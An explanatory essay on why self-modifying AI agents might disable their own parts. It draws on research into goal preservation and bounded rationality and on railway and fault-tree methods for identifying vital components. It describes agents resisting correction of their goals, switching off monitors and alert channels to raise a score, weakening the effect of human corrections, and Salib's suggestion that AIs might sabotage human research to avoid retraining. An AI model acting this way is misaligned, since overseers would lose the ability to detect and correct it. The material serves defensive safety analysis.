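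### Changing only after a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that satisfies the first step of this argument very strictly, because it changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes its components. One program works on the machine's task while a second, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the machine's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

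The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved this inequality:

utility if it makes the change now > utility if it keeps searching

The right-hand side includes the possibility of finding a better change later. The machine therefore rejects a change that would improve on its present code but rule out a greater improvement. Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every change the machine makes is optimal in this sense.

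Nobody has built a full version of the design, and it has two large limitations. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, so the machine must skip improvements whose value it can't prove. Consistent axioms can also be false. If one of them states that a certain fault never happens, the machine may correctly deduce that its detector for that fault wastes time, and remove it.

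Current self-modifying agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, replace the proof with tests. This makes them possible to build, but a good test score is much weaker evidence than a proof.

### Three ways to score a change

Everitt and colleagues asked when a perfectly rational agent would modify itself in a harmful way. In their model, the agent takes an action at each time step *t*, and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes next. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action for every possible history of actions and percepts.

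Each action combines something the agent does in the world, such as sending a message, with a choice of the policy it will use at the next step, π<sub>t+1</sub>. To leave itself unchanged, the agent selects its current policy again. In another version of the model, the agent selects its next utility function, *u*<sub>t+1</sub>, and its behaviour changes to match.

The agent also has a belief, which gives the probability of each possible percept. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later scores:

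total utility = *u*(step 1) + γ*u*(step 2) + γ²*u*(step 3) + …

The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, that is 100, and a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today.

Everitt and colleagues compare three rules for calculating *Q*, the value of an action. E is the expected value under the agent's belief, and *V* is the value of everything after the next step.

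| Agent | Value of an action | Which utility function scores the future | Which policy the agent expects to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | *Q* = E[*u*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ*V*<sup>π</sup>] | The one it will have at the time | Its current one |
| Ignorant | *Q* = E[*u*<sub>t</sub> + γ*V*<sub>t</sub><sup>π</sup>] | Its current one | Its current one |
| Realistic | *Q* = E[*u*<sub>t</sub> + γ*V*<sub>t</sub><sup>π<sub>t+1</sub></sup>] | Its current one | The one it is about to adopt |

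The subscript on *V*<sub>t</sub> means that the present utility function goes on scoring every later step.

A hedonistic agent has an incentive to change its goal to something trivial. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text and discovers that typing a certain command instead changes its utility function to "return 1", whatever happens on the board. The value of this change is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), the maximum any policy can achieve, so making the change is optimal for this agent. After that, it has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it works only to stay switched on and keep anyone from restoring the old function, though it might equally not care about being shut down.

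An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because it calculates the future as if its current policy will choose every later action, even when the action it is considering would replace that policy. It could therefore damage its own circuits without expecting a worse outcome. This is the closest match in the model to an agent that stops a process without knowing that it runs in that process.

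A realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function:

*Q*<sub>1</sub>(history, action of π<sub>t</sub>) = *Q*<sub>1</sub>(history, action of π<sub>1</sub>)

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent assigns every percept at least a small probability, so adopting that policy has lower expected utility than keeping the current one, which is also an option. An agent that always takes the best action therefore can't adopt the worse policy. Repeating the argument at each step covers all later policies.

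The theorem does not rule out all self-modification by rational agents. If two policies score equally well, the agent may switch between them, so it may drop a part that contributes nothing to its utility. The result covers only situations that the agent reaches. Scores are also based on the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that wrongly thinks a part is useless can remove it without contradicting the theorem.

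Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any self-modification at any time, so it never physically loses the ability to reverse one. They chose this assumption deliberately, because it would be a strong result to show that an agent makes only harmless changes to itself even when it could make any change. But on a real computer, an assistant that deletes its only tool for editing files can't use that tool to undo the deletion.

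### Parts that a rational agent would remove

The realistic agent protects its utility function, which can give it a reason to disable parts its designers consider essential. Everitt and colleagues give three examples.

A goal-directed agent resists when its designers try to correct a mistake in its utility function, because a corrected agent would score lower on the uncorrected function. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value would prefer to turn off that learning and keep the function it has. If the designers make the agent take random actions now and then to learn about its surroundings, it may remove this feature, because random actions usually lower its expected utility.

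In all three cases, the agent disables the part by choice. It understands what the part does, but its present goal gives the part too little weight. Avoiding this requires a utility function that gives the agent a reason to keep such parts, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how to define a good one.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that corrupts its own information. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent wouldn't change its utility function but might still alter the chess program so that it reports a win. For the eight-part assistant, these two actions can differ only slightly. Suppose its utility falls by one point each time the monitor reports a problem. The assistant could then increase its utility by disabling the alert channel, without changing its utility function or making fewer errors.

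### When stopping altogether scores highest

The most extreme way for an agent to disable part of itself is to stop itself entirely. Wang and colleagues list self-termination among the failures that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring documented in self-modifying agents in 2011. A seemingly harmless choice of scale can cause such a failure, as a small calculation shows.

If an agent scores between 0 and 1 at every step while it runs, and 0 at every step after it stops, then stopping is worth 0. This is the lowest possible value, so the agent never gains by stopping. Subtracting 1 from every score it gets while running moves those scores to between −1 and 0. If the agent couldn't stop, this wouldn't change how the policies rank, because every policy's total would fall by the same 1/(1 − γ). But stopping is still worth 0, which is now the highest possible value.

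A designer could easily make this mistake by deducting a point for each wrong payment an assistant makes and awarding nothing for correct ones. The assistant would then get the highest possible score by stopping its gateway, or by disabling only its payment tool and continuing to answer mail. The designer could remove this incentive by also deducting points for unpaid invoices, whether or not the assistant is running.

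### A check that matters once in a thousand tasks

An agent with a sensible goal can still disable a useful part if it tests the part badly. Suppose someone gives the assistant a check that compares a supplier's bank details with those on earlier invoices before each payment. The check costs 1 unit per task. Once in 1,000 tasks, it stops a fraudulent payment that would cost 5,000 units.

Over 1,000 tasks, the check costs 1,000 units and saves 5,000 on average, so removing it loses 4,000 on average. If the assistant tests the removal by working through 100 tasks without the check, the probability that none is fraudulent is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. In about nine trials out of ten, the assistant therefore saves 100 units and sees no harm.

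On average, the trials correctly show that removing the check is harmful. About one in ten includes a fraud and shows a large loss, so the expected result of a trial is 100 − 0.1 × 5,000 = −400 units. But an assistant that runs only one trial will usually see no fraud and a misleading gain of 100 units. If it tested removing each of ten such checks this way, it would probably conclude that about nine were useless.

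Trials need to be much longer to help. The assistant needs nearly 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of meeting at least one fraud, and even more to show that removing the check is worthwhile. The check is worth keeping if frauds occur more often than once in 5,000 tasks. After 100 tasks without fraud, the assistant can rule out, with 95% confidence, only fraud rates above about 3%, which is roughly 150 times that threshold. Ruling out rates above 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 tasks without fraud. These figures assume that each task carries the same independent risk, which might not hold if real fraudsters notice that the check is gone.

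A rational agent would combine the trial's results with what it already believed. Suppose that before the trial the assistant thought it equally likely that frauds occur once in 1,000 tasks or never. After 100 tasks without fraud, the probability that frauds occur falls only from 50% to 47.5%. Removing the check would then save 1 unit per task but lose an expected 0.475 × 5 ≈ 2.4 units to fraud, so the assistant should keep the check.

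Even this assistant can reason soundly and still make the wrong decision. If it keeps the check on and tracks how often the check is needed, 1,386 tasks without a fraud would lower the probability that frauds occur once in 1,000 tasks to 20%, and removing the check would start to look worthwhile. But if frauds do occur at that rate, there is about a 25% chance that the first 1,386 tasks will include none. The bank-detail check is a standby part, and how to recognise such parts is a separate question.

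### Small errors in choosing

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes an agent that always takes the best action by its own calculation, which no real agent does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent make small errors.

They first considered what they call an ε-optimizer, an agent whose choices cost it at most ε in expected total utility compared with the best possible choices. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, the future utility that it expects to lose can be as large as:

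min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially with *t*, and the second is the maximum possible loss. The first term grows because of discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start can adopt a policy that will lose ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup> at step *t*.

If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the agent can gain at most 100, and its worst possible loss is 0.1 at the start, about 2 after 300 steps and about 15 after 500. After about 690 steps the worst possible loss reaches 100, so the agent may have become completely useless by its original standards. An agent that has the same error but can't modify itself never loses more than 0.1.

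The definition also allows complete failure in a rare case. Suppose an event has a probability of ε(1 − γ), which is 0.001 with these numbers. If the agent loses everything whenever the event occurs, its expected loss is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, exactly the error the definition allows. An ε-optimizer could therefore remove the only part that handles a one-in-a-thousand emergency and still count as nearly optimal.

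Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong belief about the world, or too strong a preference for the near future. In all three cases, the worst possible loss stays the same over time, with or without self-modification, because the agent never adopts a policy that looks worse to it.

A constant loss can still be large. For an agent whose belief about each next percept is off by at most ε, the worst possible loss is at most:

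2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

An assistant that assigns almost no probability to a fraud that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has an error of about 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the formula allows a loss of up to 18 out of 100. So under these assumptions, the mistaken belief that leads an agent to drop a rarely needed check won't get steadily worse, but it may cause large losses from the first day.

Whether the exponential result is worrying depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care much less about later years, the agent has lost at most ε and there is no problem. If they added discounting to make the calculation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think more likely, the losses in later years matter.

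The formula describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do this badly. Their model also leaves out people who notice the decline and correct it. Regular review gives an agent this added protection, as long as the agent hasn't disabled whatever makes the review possible.

### Edits that raise the score and weaken learning

Wang and colleagues examined a different kind of damage, in which an agent's edits improve its score on the available data but leave it less able to learn from new data. They call this the utility-learning tension. In their model, the agent makes an edit when it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility. The Gödel machine uses a similar rule, but here the utility may be as limited as a score on a small set of tests.

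Their main theorem concerns the set of predictors (rules for turning inputs into answers) that an agent can reach by editing itself. They measure the flexibility of a set of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. A very flexible set can fit any labels on a small sample, even random ones, so a good fit to the sample is weak evidence that a predictor will do well on new cases.

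The theorem concerns the set of all predictors that the agent could reach through any permitted sequence of edits. A learner can guarantee good results for every possible source of data from a fixed number of examples if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. In that case, a standard bound gives the number of examples needed.

The theorem applies to the combined set, not to each version of the agent separately. A set that contains a single predictor has a VC dimension of zero, the lowest possible, but an agent that can move freely among all such sets can reach every predictor. A reviewer who approved each version because it looked simple would miss how many predictors the agent could reach.

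Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The first accepts an edit only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the real improvement required. The factor of 2 is needed because the measured error may be ε too low for the new version and ε too high for the old one. The second gate keeps the agent within a set of predictors fixed before anyone looks at the validation data.

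With high probability, each accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ, which limits how many edits the agent can make. For example, if the error starts at 30% and cannot fall below 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten edits.

An agent can also lose the ability to learn a task by reducing its own memory. Suppose it has to learn a threshold, such as the invoice number after which a supplier changed its prices. This is among the easiest kinds of task to learn, with a VC dimension of 1. If the agent then moves to cheaper hardware with a fixed number of memory states, there are more possible thresholds than states. Two different thresholds must therefore sometimes leave the agent in the same state, and it will answer wrongly for one of them. Wang and colleagues use this argument to show that cutting memory can make a learnable task unlearnable. On a short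 test with only a few thresholds, the smaller memory might appear to save money without reducing accuracy.

The theorem is about guarantees, and an agent without a guarantee may still learn well from the data it encounters. Wang and colleagues' strongest negative result also assumes an agent that values flexibility for its own sake, which few designers would want. Their experiments used small statistical models and artificial data. In one, the careless policy accepted any increase in flexibility that didn't worsen the fit to 150 training examples, 35% of which had the wrong label. These conditions are very different from those of a language-model agent editing its harness, so the size of the effect in practice remains uncertain.

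Their warning about the gates seems to apply more broadly. An agent pursuing a higher score may gain by weakening the gate that rejects its edits. The gate therefore needs protection from the agent, either by making it impossible to change or by having another gate review every change to it. The other gate would then need protection too, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

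The same three researchers extend the point to human correction in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They describe an agent that learns from task rewards and people's corrections. It edits its learning rule so that corrections have less and less effect, although the correction procedure still runs. An ordinary test of task performance wouldn't detect this change. The researchers present the scenario as a hypothesis about what agents might do.

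### Whether an agent would avoid improving itself

Many arguments about AI risk assume that a capable agent would improve itself as soon as it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an agent would often have good reasons not to. An improved version might have different goals, and it would be better at pursuing them. It could compete with the original for resources or destroy it, so the original would face the same danger from its successor that people may face from a more capable AI.

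Salib shares Omohundro's premise that a realistic agent rejects a change that is bad by its present goal, though Salib's conclusion may seem to contradict Omohundro's argument. Salib adds that an agent often can't tell in advance whether training a better version will preserve that goal.

Salib argues that an agent can't count on passing on its goals by training a successor with the same objective, because training with an objective doesn't reliably produce an agent that pursues it. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered them all before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys. An agent like this would not want a successor that cared only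 about chests.

An exact copy would share the original's learned goals but might still compete with it. For example, if an agent's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy's goal is to do the bending itself, so the two compete. Salib considers faster hardware a safer improvement, although an agent that thinks much faster might behave differently.

Salib's prediction depends on agents learning to recognise the danger first, then to improve themselves, and only then to give a successor the right goals. He expects this order because each ability seems to require most of the one before it. Agents would then pause at roughly human ability until they could give a successor the right goals. Competition could still push them to continue, as it pushes companies and countries, but Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate more easily than people because they could show each other their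 code.

Salib's evidence about AI systems comes from GPT-4, which he judged able to explain the danger but not very good at machine-learning research. None of the later agents that edited their own harnesses or retrained their own model showed the reluctance he predicts. This doesn't refute him, because people set up most of the editing loops and Irregular's agent may not have recognised the model as its own.

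Salib's argument also applies better to new training than to disabling a tool. Training can alter what an agent values in ways that nobody can read from the weights. Disabling a search tool leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent has less reason to expect its goals to change. An agent could therefore accept the argument and still remove tools, checks and monitors.

An agent that avoids retraining itself because it wants to protect its goals has the same reason to avoid being retrained by its operator. Salib suggests that AI systems might hold back human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. He presents this as something that could protect people from dangerous superhuman systems, but it would also mean that agents were deliberately disabling people's means of correcting them.

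### Finding out which kind of disabling happened

An agent can use the same command to disable part of itself on purpose, by mistake or as a side effect. Suppose the assistant is short of memory and stops its monitor. The log shows a stop command and a process number, which fit all three explanations. The assistant's own account may help, but a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it acted.

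If an assistant stops a process that is its own monitor, the operator can get better evidence of why by repeating the task with different information. The operator can restore the assistant to its earlier state and tell it that the process is its monitor. If the assistant now leaves the process running, the original shutdown was probably a side effect. If it stops the process again, the operator can repeat the test with accurate figures for how often the monitor is needed and how much harm its absence causes. If the assistant then keeps the monitor running, it had probably misjudged the monitor's value. If it still stops the monitor, it is probably doing so by choice.

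Each version needs many runs, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. The assistant may also infer from the added information that someone is testing it, or that the operator wants the monitor left alone. The operator can check for this by adding an equally prominent note about an unimportant process. If the assistant leaves that process alone too, it may be avoiding anything the operator mentions.

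The remedy depends on why the agent disabled part of itself. A clear label on the process may prevent the agent from disabling it as a side effect, and better figures or a longer trial may prevent it from doing so by mistake. These measures don't help when the agent disables the process by choice, since it already has the relevant facts. The operator then has to change the agent's goal or remove its ability to stop the monitor.

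## How to tell vital parts from non-vital ones

An operator who wants to keep an agent from disabling its vital parts first has to decide which parts are vital. Protecting every part would rule out useful changes, such as replacing a slow search tool. But if the operator protected only the parts the agent uses most, the agent could still disable the monitor, the backups and anything else that matters only when something goes wrong.

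A part is vital if losing it would end a stated function of the system, given what else is working. The function has to be specified first because a part can be vital to one function and irrelevant to another. For example, the eight-part assistant pays invoices just as well without its monitor, but nobody finds out when it pays the wrong ones.

### Three functions

People usually measure how well an agent does its task. The invoice assistant does its task if it reads the mail, looks up the supplier and makes the payment.

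An agent should also avoid harmful actions and tell a person about problems. The monitor, the alert channel and the check on suppliers' bank details help it do this.

The third function is recovering from failure, which means returning to a working state after a crash, a bad edit or a lost file. It depends on the supervisor and on saved copies of files, and nobody sees it in use on an ordinary day.

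These functions can conflict. Stopping the gateway quickly prevents further wrong payments, but it also ends the task and cuts off the alert channel. Restarting a crashed gateway restores service, but the assistant may then resume whatever it was doing wrong. An operator who asks only whether the system still works will miss these trade-offs.

Railway engineers sometimes combine the functions too. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) for its train control system defines criticality as the point at which failures make a system "unusable and/or unsafe". This definition covers very different failures, such as a train that can't move and one that can't stop.

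### Vital circuits on the railway

Railway engineers use "vital" to mean vital for safety. ERA defines a part of the signalling system as non-vital if its failure doesn't directly endanger trains or reduce the integrity of the system. A fault that turns every signal red may stop all traffic, but it is a "right side failure" because trains are as well protected as before. A "wrong side failure" reduces protection, and ERA calls it "protected" if another part of the system still provides acceptable protection.

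A railway signal has a "false proceed" failure when, for example, it shows go instead of stop. US railways must report each such failure within 15 days, whether or not it causes an accident, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *2005 Signal Train Control* (2005). The rule sorts failures by the function they damage, so a cheap relay can matter as much as an expensive computer.

Signal engineers also choose what happens when a vital circuit fails. US federal rules (eCFR) require control circuits that affect train safety to follow the closed circuit principle. Under *49 C.F.R. § 236.786 Principle, closed circuit*, current normally flows through the circuit, and if a wire breaks or the power fails, the equipment moves to its most restrictive condition. For a signal, that would usually mean stop.

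Unlike the railway's arrangement, most alert channels stay silent unless there is a problem, so a person who receives no alerts can't tell whether nothing is wrong or the monitor has stopped working. An operator can get closer to that arrangement by having the monitor send a short message every hour through the same channel as its alerts. A missing message is then a warning, as long as something outside the assistant notices that it is missing.

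An agent may have no state as safe as a stopped train's. If the assistant stops halfway through a batch of payments, some suppliers have their money and others don't, and a careless restart may pay some of them twice. Designers therefore need to decide what the assistant can still do in its most restrictive state. It might keep reading mail but make no payments until a person has checked the batch.

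### Tracing failures forwards and backwards

Engineers have two standard ways of working out what depends on a part. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with the parts. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail and works out what each failure does to the system. For the assistant, a few lines of such an analysis might look like this:

| Failure | Doing the task | Keeping people safe and informed | Recovering |
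|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway stops | Work stops at once | Alerts stop too | Supervisor restarts it |
| Gateway hangs but its process still runs | Work stops | Alerts stop too | Supervisor may not notice |
| Memory store stops | File search takes over | No effect | No effect |
| Memory store returns outdated notes | Answers may be wrong, and file search doesn't take over | The monitor may miss the errors | Nothing triggers a repair |
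| Monitor stops | No effect | Nobody gets reports | No effect |
| Configuration file becomes malformed | No effect until a restart | No effect until a restart | Gateway can't restart |

As the table shows, asking what happens if a part fails is often too vague, because the answer depends on how it fails. The assistant copes well when its memory store stops, because it has a fallback, but badly when the store keeps running and returns last year's bank details. An agent that tested the store only by switching it off would underestimate the damage a faulty one can do.

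A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "the assistant can't do its task", and works back to its causes. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes two main ways of joining causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough. An AND gate means that all of them have to happen, as when a main part and its substitute both fail. (These gates are symbols in a diagram and have nothing to do with the assistant's gateway.)

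If every task requires looking something up, the assistant's tree reads as follows:

service fails if the model fails OR the gateway fails OR (the memory store fails AND file search fails)

The analyst then reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of parts whose joint loss ends the function. It is minimal if putting any one of those parts back would restore the function, with everything else working. Losing the gateway and the memory store together ends service, but this isn't a minimal cut set, because losing the gateway alone would have done so. The assistant's minimal cut sets are:

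| Function | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| Doing the task | {model}, {gateway}, {memory store, file search} |
| Reporting problems to a person | {monitor}, {gateway}, {alert channel} |
| Restarting after a gateway crash | {supervisor}, {configuration file} |

A cut set with one member is a single point of failure. Six of the eight parts are single points of failure for at least one function. The other two, the memory store and file search, can each replace the other. An operator who considered only the task would find just two of these six and might leave the monitor, the alert channel, the supervisor and the configuration file unprotected.

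Failure modes and effects analysis is good for finding out what one part does, but it usually takes failures one at a time, so it can miss combinations. A fault tree handles combinations well, but only for the unwanted events that someone thought to analyse. If nobody draws a tree for "no person hears about a problem", the monitor won't appear in any cut set.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency turned away from estimating probabilities after an early calculation put a mission's chance of success unacceptably low. It relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis and other qualitative methods instead, and began to reconsider only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry had turned to probability estimates sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Haasl, Roberts and colleagues (1981) set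 out fault tree analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*, which NASA calls the leading technical source on the method.

Cut sets alone don't show how likely a failure is. *Report on safety critical components* (2017) raises this objection to the "single fault" criterion in aviation, which requires a system to perform its safety function even if any one component fails. A single point of failure may almost never fail, so the criterion can direct attention to the wrong components.

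The objection is reasonable for parts that wear out or crash by accident. It is weaker for an agent that can switch parts off, because a part's past failure rate is poor evidence of how likely the agent is to disable it. A monitor that has run for ten years without a fault will still stop if the agent sends it a stop command.

### Measuring how much a part matters

Birnbaum importance, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in the 1960s, puts a number on what a function loses when a part fails:

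importance of a part = P(function works if the part works) − P(function works if the part fails)

P stands for probability. A part scores 1 if the function always works with it and never without it, and 0 if it makes no difference.

Suppose that at any given moment the model works with probability 0.99, the gateway with 0.99, the memory store with 0.95 and file search with 0.90. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each part fails independently of the others. Looking something up fails only if both the memory store and file search are down, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. So the assistant can do its task with probability:

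0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.975

If the gateway works, the service needs only the model and one way of looking things up, so its chance of working is 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.985. If the gateway fails, that chance is zero, so the gateway's importance is 0.985.

If the memory store works, file search doesn't matter, and the probability of service is 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.980. If the memory store fails, the assistant relies on file search, and the probability falls to 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.882. The memory store's importance is the difference, 0.098, or about a tenth of the gateway's.

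The next table adds the other functions, assuming that the monitor, alert channel, supervisor and configuration file each work with probability 0.99.

| Part | Doing the task | Reporting problems | Restarting after a gateway crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.985 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway | 0.985 | 0.980 | Not applicable |
| Memory store | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |
| File search | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor | 0 | 0.980 | 0 |
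| Alert channel | 0 | 0.980 | 0 |
| Supervisor | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Configuration file | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |

A part's importance score doesn't depend on its own reliability. This makes the score useful for deciding what an agent may switch off, since switching a part off makes its failure certain. An engineer choosing which part to improve would multiply the score by the probability that the part fails. This gives 0.985 × 0.01, or about 0.010, for the gateway and 0.098 × 0.05, or about 0.005, for the memory store. By that calculation, the gateway matters about twice as much as the memory store, rather than ten times as much.

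### Importance changes as parts go off

Each part's score depends on which other parts are available. When file search is off, the assistant has no substitute for the memory store, so the store's importance for service rises from 0.098 to 0.980 even though the store itself is unchanged.

Testing parts one at a time can mislead an agent. Switching off only file search lowers the probability of service from 97.5% to 93.1%, and switching off only the memory store lowers it to 88.2%. An agent might find either loss tolerable and drop both parts, but the probability of service would then fall to zero, a far larger drop than the two separate losses combined. A correct list of dispensable parts can therefore become wrong once the agent removes the first part on it.

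The remedy is to recalculate which parts are vital after every change, starting from what is working now. For the assistant, a simple rule would let the agent switch off either the memory store or file search, but only while the other is working. Minimal cut sets make this easy to check. If a change leaves only one working member of a cut set, that member becomes a single point of failure.

Parts can also affect each other's reliability, which the simple calculation leaves out. The supervisor scores 0 for service in the table because the gateway can pass on messages without it. But the gateway's 0.99 may depend heavily on the supervisor. Suppose the gateway runs for an average of 99 hours between crashes and is down for an average of one hour after each, because the supervisor fixes most crashes in seconds and a person fixes the rest. The gateway is then available 99% of the time. Without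 the supervisor, a person might take an average of 11 hours to notice a crash and restart the gateway. Its availability would fall to 99/110, or 90%, and the probability of service would drop from 97.5% to about 88.7%. An agent that switched off the supervisor and watched for an afternoon would probably see no change.

Assuming that parts fail independently can also make a pair of parts look safer than it is. ERA uses the term "common-mode fault" for a fault shared by items that are meant to be independent. If the memory store and file search both need the same disk, and the disk fails 1% of the time, the probability that the assistant can't look anything up rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. The disk is also a single point of failure, but it isn't one of the eight parts, so the calculation would miss it unless someone added it.

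### Task success hides safety parts

The monitor's importance is 0 for doing the task and 0.980 for reporting problems. If an operator judges changes only by how many invoices the assistant handles correctly, removing the monitor will appear harmless, however carefully the operator runs the test. A longer test would eventually reveal the effect of removing the bank-detail check, which catches one fraud in 1,000 payments, but not the effect of removing the monitor, because the number of correctly handled invoices doesn't depend on whether anyone would have received a warning.

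The monitor may even appear harmful. Suppose it uses so much of the computer's memory that the model's probability of working falls from 0.99 to 0.98. The probability of service is then about 0.965 with the monitor and 0.975 without it, so its importance for the task is about −0.01. A system that keeps whichever version completes more tasks would tend to remove the monitor, even though this lowers the probability of reporting problems from 0.97 to zero.

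OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened internal monitoring while doing routine coding jobs, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An operator could try to solve this by combining the functions in one score, but the result then depends on the weights. If task success counts for 99% of the score and reporting for 1%, removing the monitor in the example above subtracts about 0.0097 points for reporting and adds about 0.0098 for the task, so the combined score slightly favours removal. Setting a minimum for each function avoids this problem. For example, an operator might require at least 90% for service and 95% for reporting. The assistant could then switch off file search, which leaves service at 93.1%, but not the memory store or the monitor.

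Another option is to make the task depend on the safety part. If the assistant may pay invoices only while the monitor and the alert channel are working, the monitor's importance for service rises from 0 to about 0.965, and anyone measuring task success will notice its absence. With the figures in the table, the probability of service drops from 97.5% to 95.6%, because the assistant now also stops when either part fails by accident. The agent then has a reason to keep the monitor running but not to keep it accurate, since payments would still go through if the monitor's alarm threshold were absurdly high.

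Railways show the loss of a safety part more directly. In ERA's "isolation mode", the on-board train control equipment is disconnected from the brakes. The train may still move, but the driver sees an indication that the equipment is disconnected. For an agent, the equivalent would be a notice that stays visible to the operator while the monitor is off.

### Standby parts

File search is a standby part, because the assistant uses it only when the memory store fails. While the memory store works, file search makes no difference to service. During the 5% of the time when the memory store is down, the importance of file search is 0.980. Its average importance for service is therefore 0.05 × 0.980 = 0.049.

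A part with a low average effect may therefore make a small difference all the time or a very large one on rare occasions. An agent that sees only the average can't tell which, and a count of how often it has used each part is even less informative. A better test is to ask which event would require the part, what else would handle that event, and how bad the result would be if nothing did. If nobody can name such an event, the part may be dispensable.

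The parts OpenClaw keeps for recovery include a copy of the last working settings and diagnostic commands that run even when the gateway can't start. An agent tidying up a healthy installation might find that neither has been used recently. They are needed only after the gateway has failed, and by then an agent that works through the gateway can't put them back.

Standby parts can also fail unnoticed. OpenClaw guards against one way this could happen. When it displays its settings, it may replace passwords with placeholders such as a row of asterisks. If an agent wrote that display back to the settings file, and OpenClaw then saved the file as its good copy, the copy would contain asterisks instead of passwords, and nobody would find out until they needed it. OpenClaw therefore doesn't update its good copy from settings that contain such placeholders.

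ERA calls the time between a fault's appearance and its discovery the fault detection time. This may be seconds for a part in constant use, but a fault in a standby part can go unnoticed until an emergency unless someone tests the part. Suppose a backup tool breaks once in 1,000 days on average. If the operator tests it every 100 days and repairs any fault at once, it will be broken about 5% of the time, because a fault goes undetected for 50 days on average. Testing every ten days reduces this to about 0.5%. If nobody ever tests the tool, the probability that it is broken after 1,000 days is about 63%.

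The most convincing test is to cause or simulate a failure and see what happens. An operator can stop the memory store and see whether file search takes over, or send the monitor a harmless fake problem and see whether a person receives the alert. The fake problem tests the monitor, the gateway and the alert channel together, which is better than checking that three processes are running. To test the supervisor, the operator can stop the gateway and time the restart.

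Staging an event can cause harm if it removes protection people rely on. The eCFR's rail rules forbid interfering with a device's normal functioning, "in testing or otherwise", without first providing for the safety that depends on it. Likewise, before turning off the assistant's monitor to see how it behaves, an operator should suspend payments or have a person approve each one. Testing a copy of the assistant that has no access to real money would be safer still.

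### How OpenClaw changed its list

An operator who knows which parts are vital still has to set permissions that protect them. One way is to list the vital settings and forbid the agent to change them. OpenClaw began with a hand-written list of settings that its agents could not change through gateway, their tool for changing settings.

GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), a security notice from April, reports that the list of settings the agent can't change omitted several that only the operator should control. OpenClaw's developers lengthened the list in response, in version 2026.4.20. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the list had not kept up with the settings, and that version 2026.4.23 replaced it with a short list of what the agent may change. The tool rejects all other changes.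 The version numbers suggest that both updates date from April 2026. Neither notice reports an agent misusing the gap.

Mistakes in a list of forbidden changes have different consequences from mistakes in a list of permitted changes. Suppose each new version of a program adds two sensitive settings, and the developers overlook one in four. After 12 versions, a list of forbidden changes is missing six settings. Nothing alerts the developers to these gaps, because an agent can change an unlisted setting without being blocked. With a list of permitted changes, the six overlooked settings stay protected, because the agent can change only what is listed.

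The developers may also forget to permit something useful, in which case the tool refuses a reasonable request and the user can complain. The new arrangement resembles the closed circuit principle because an omission makes the tool more restrictive and somebody is likely to notice.

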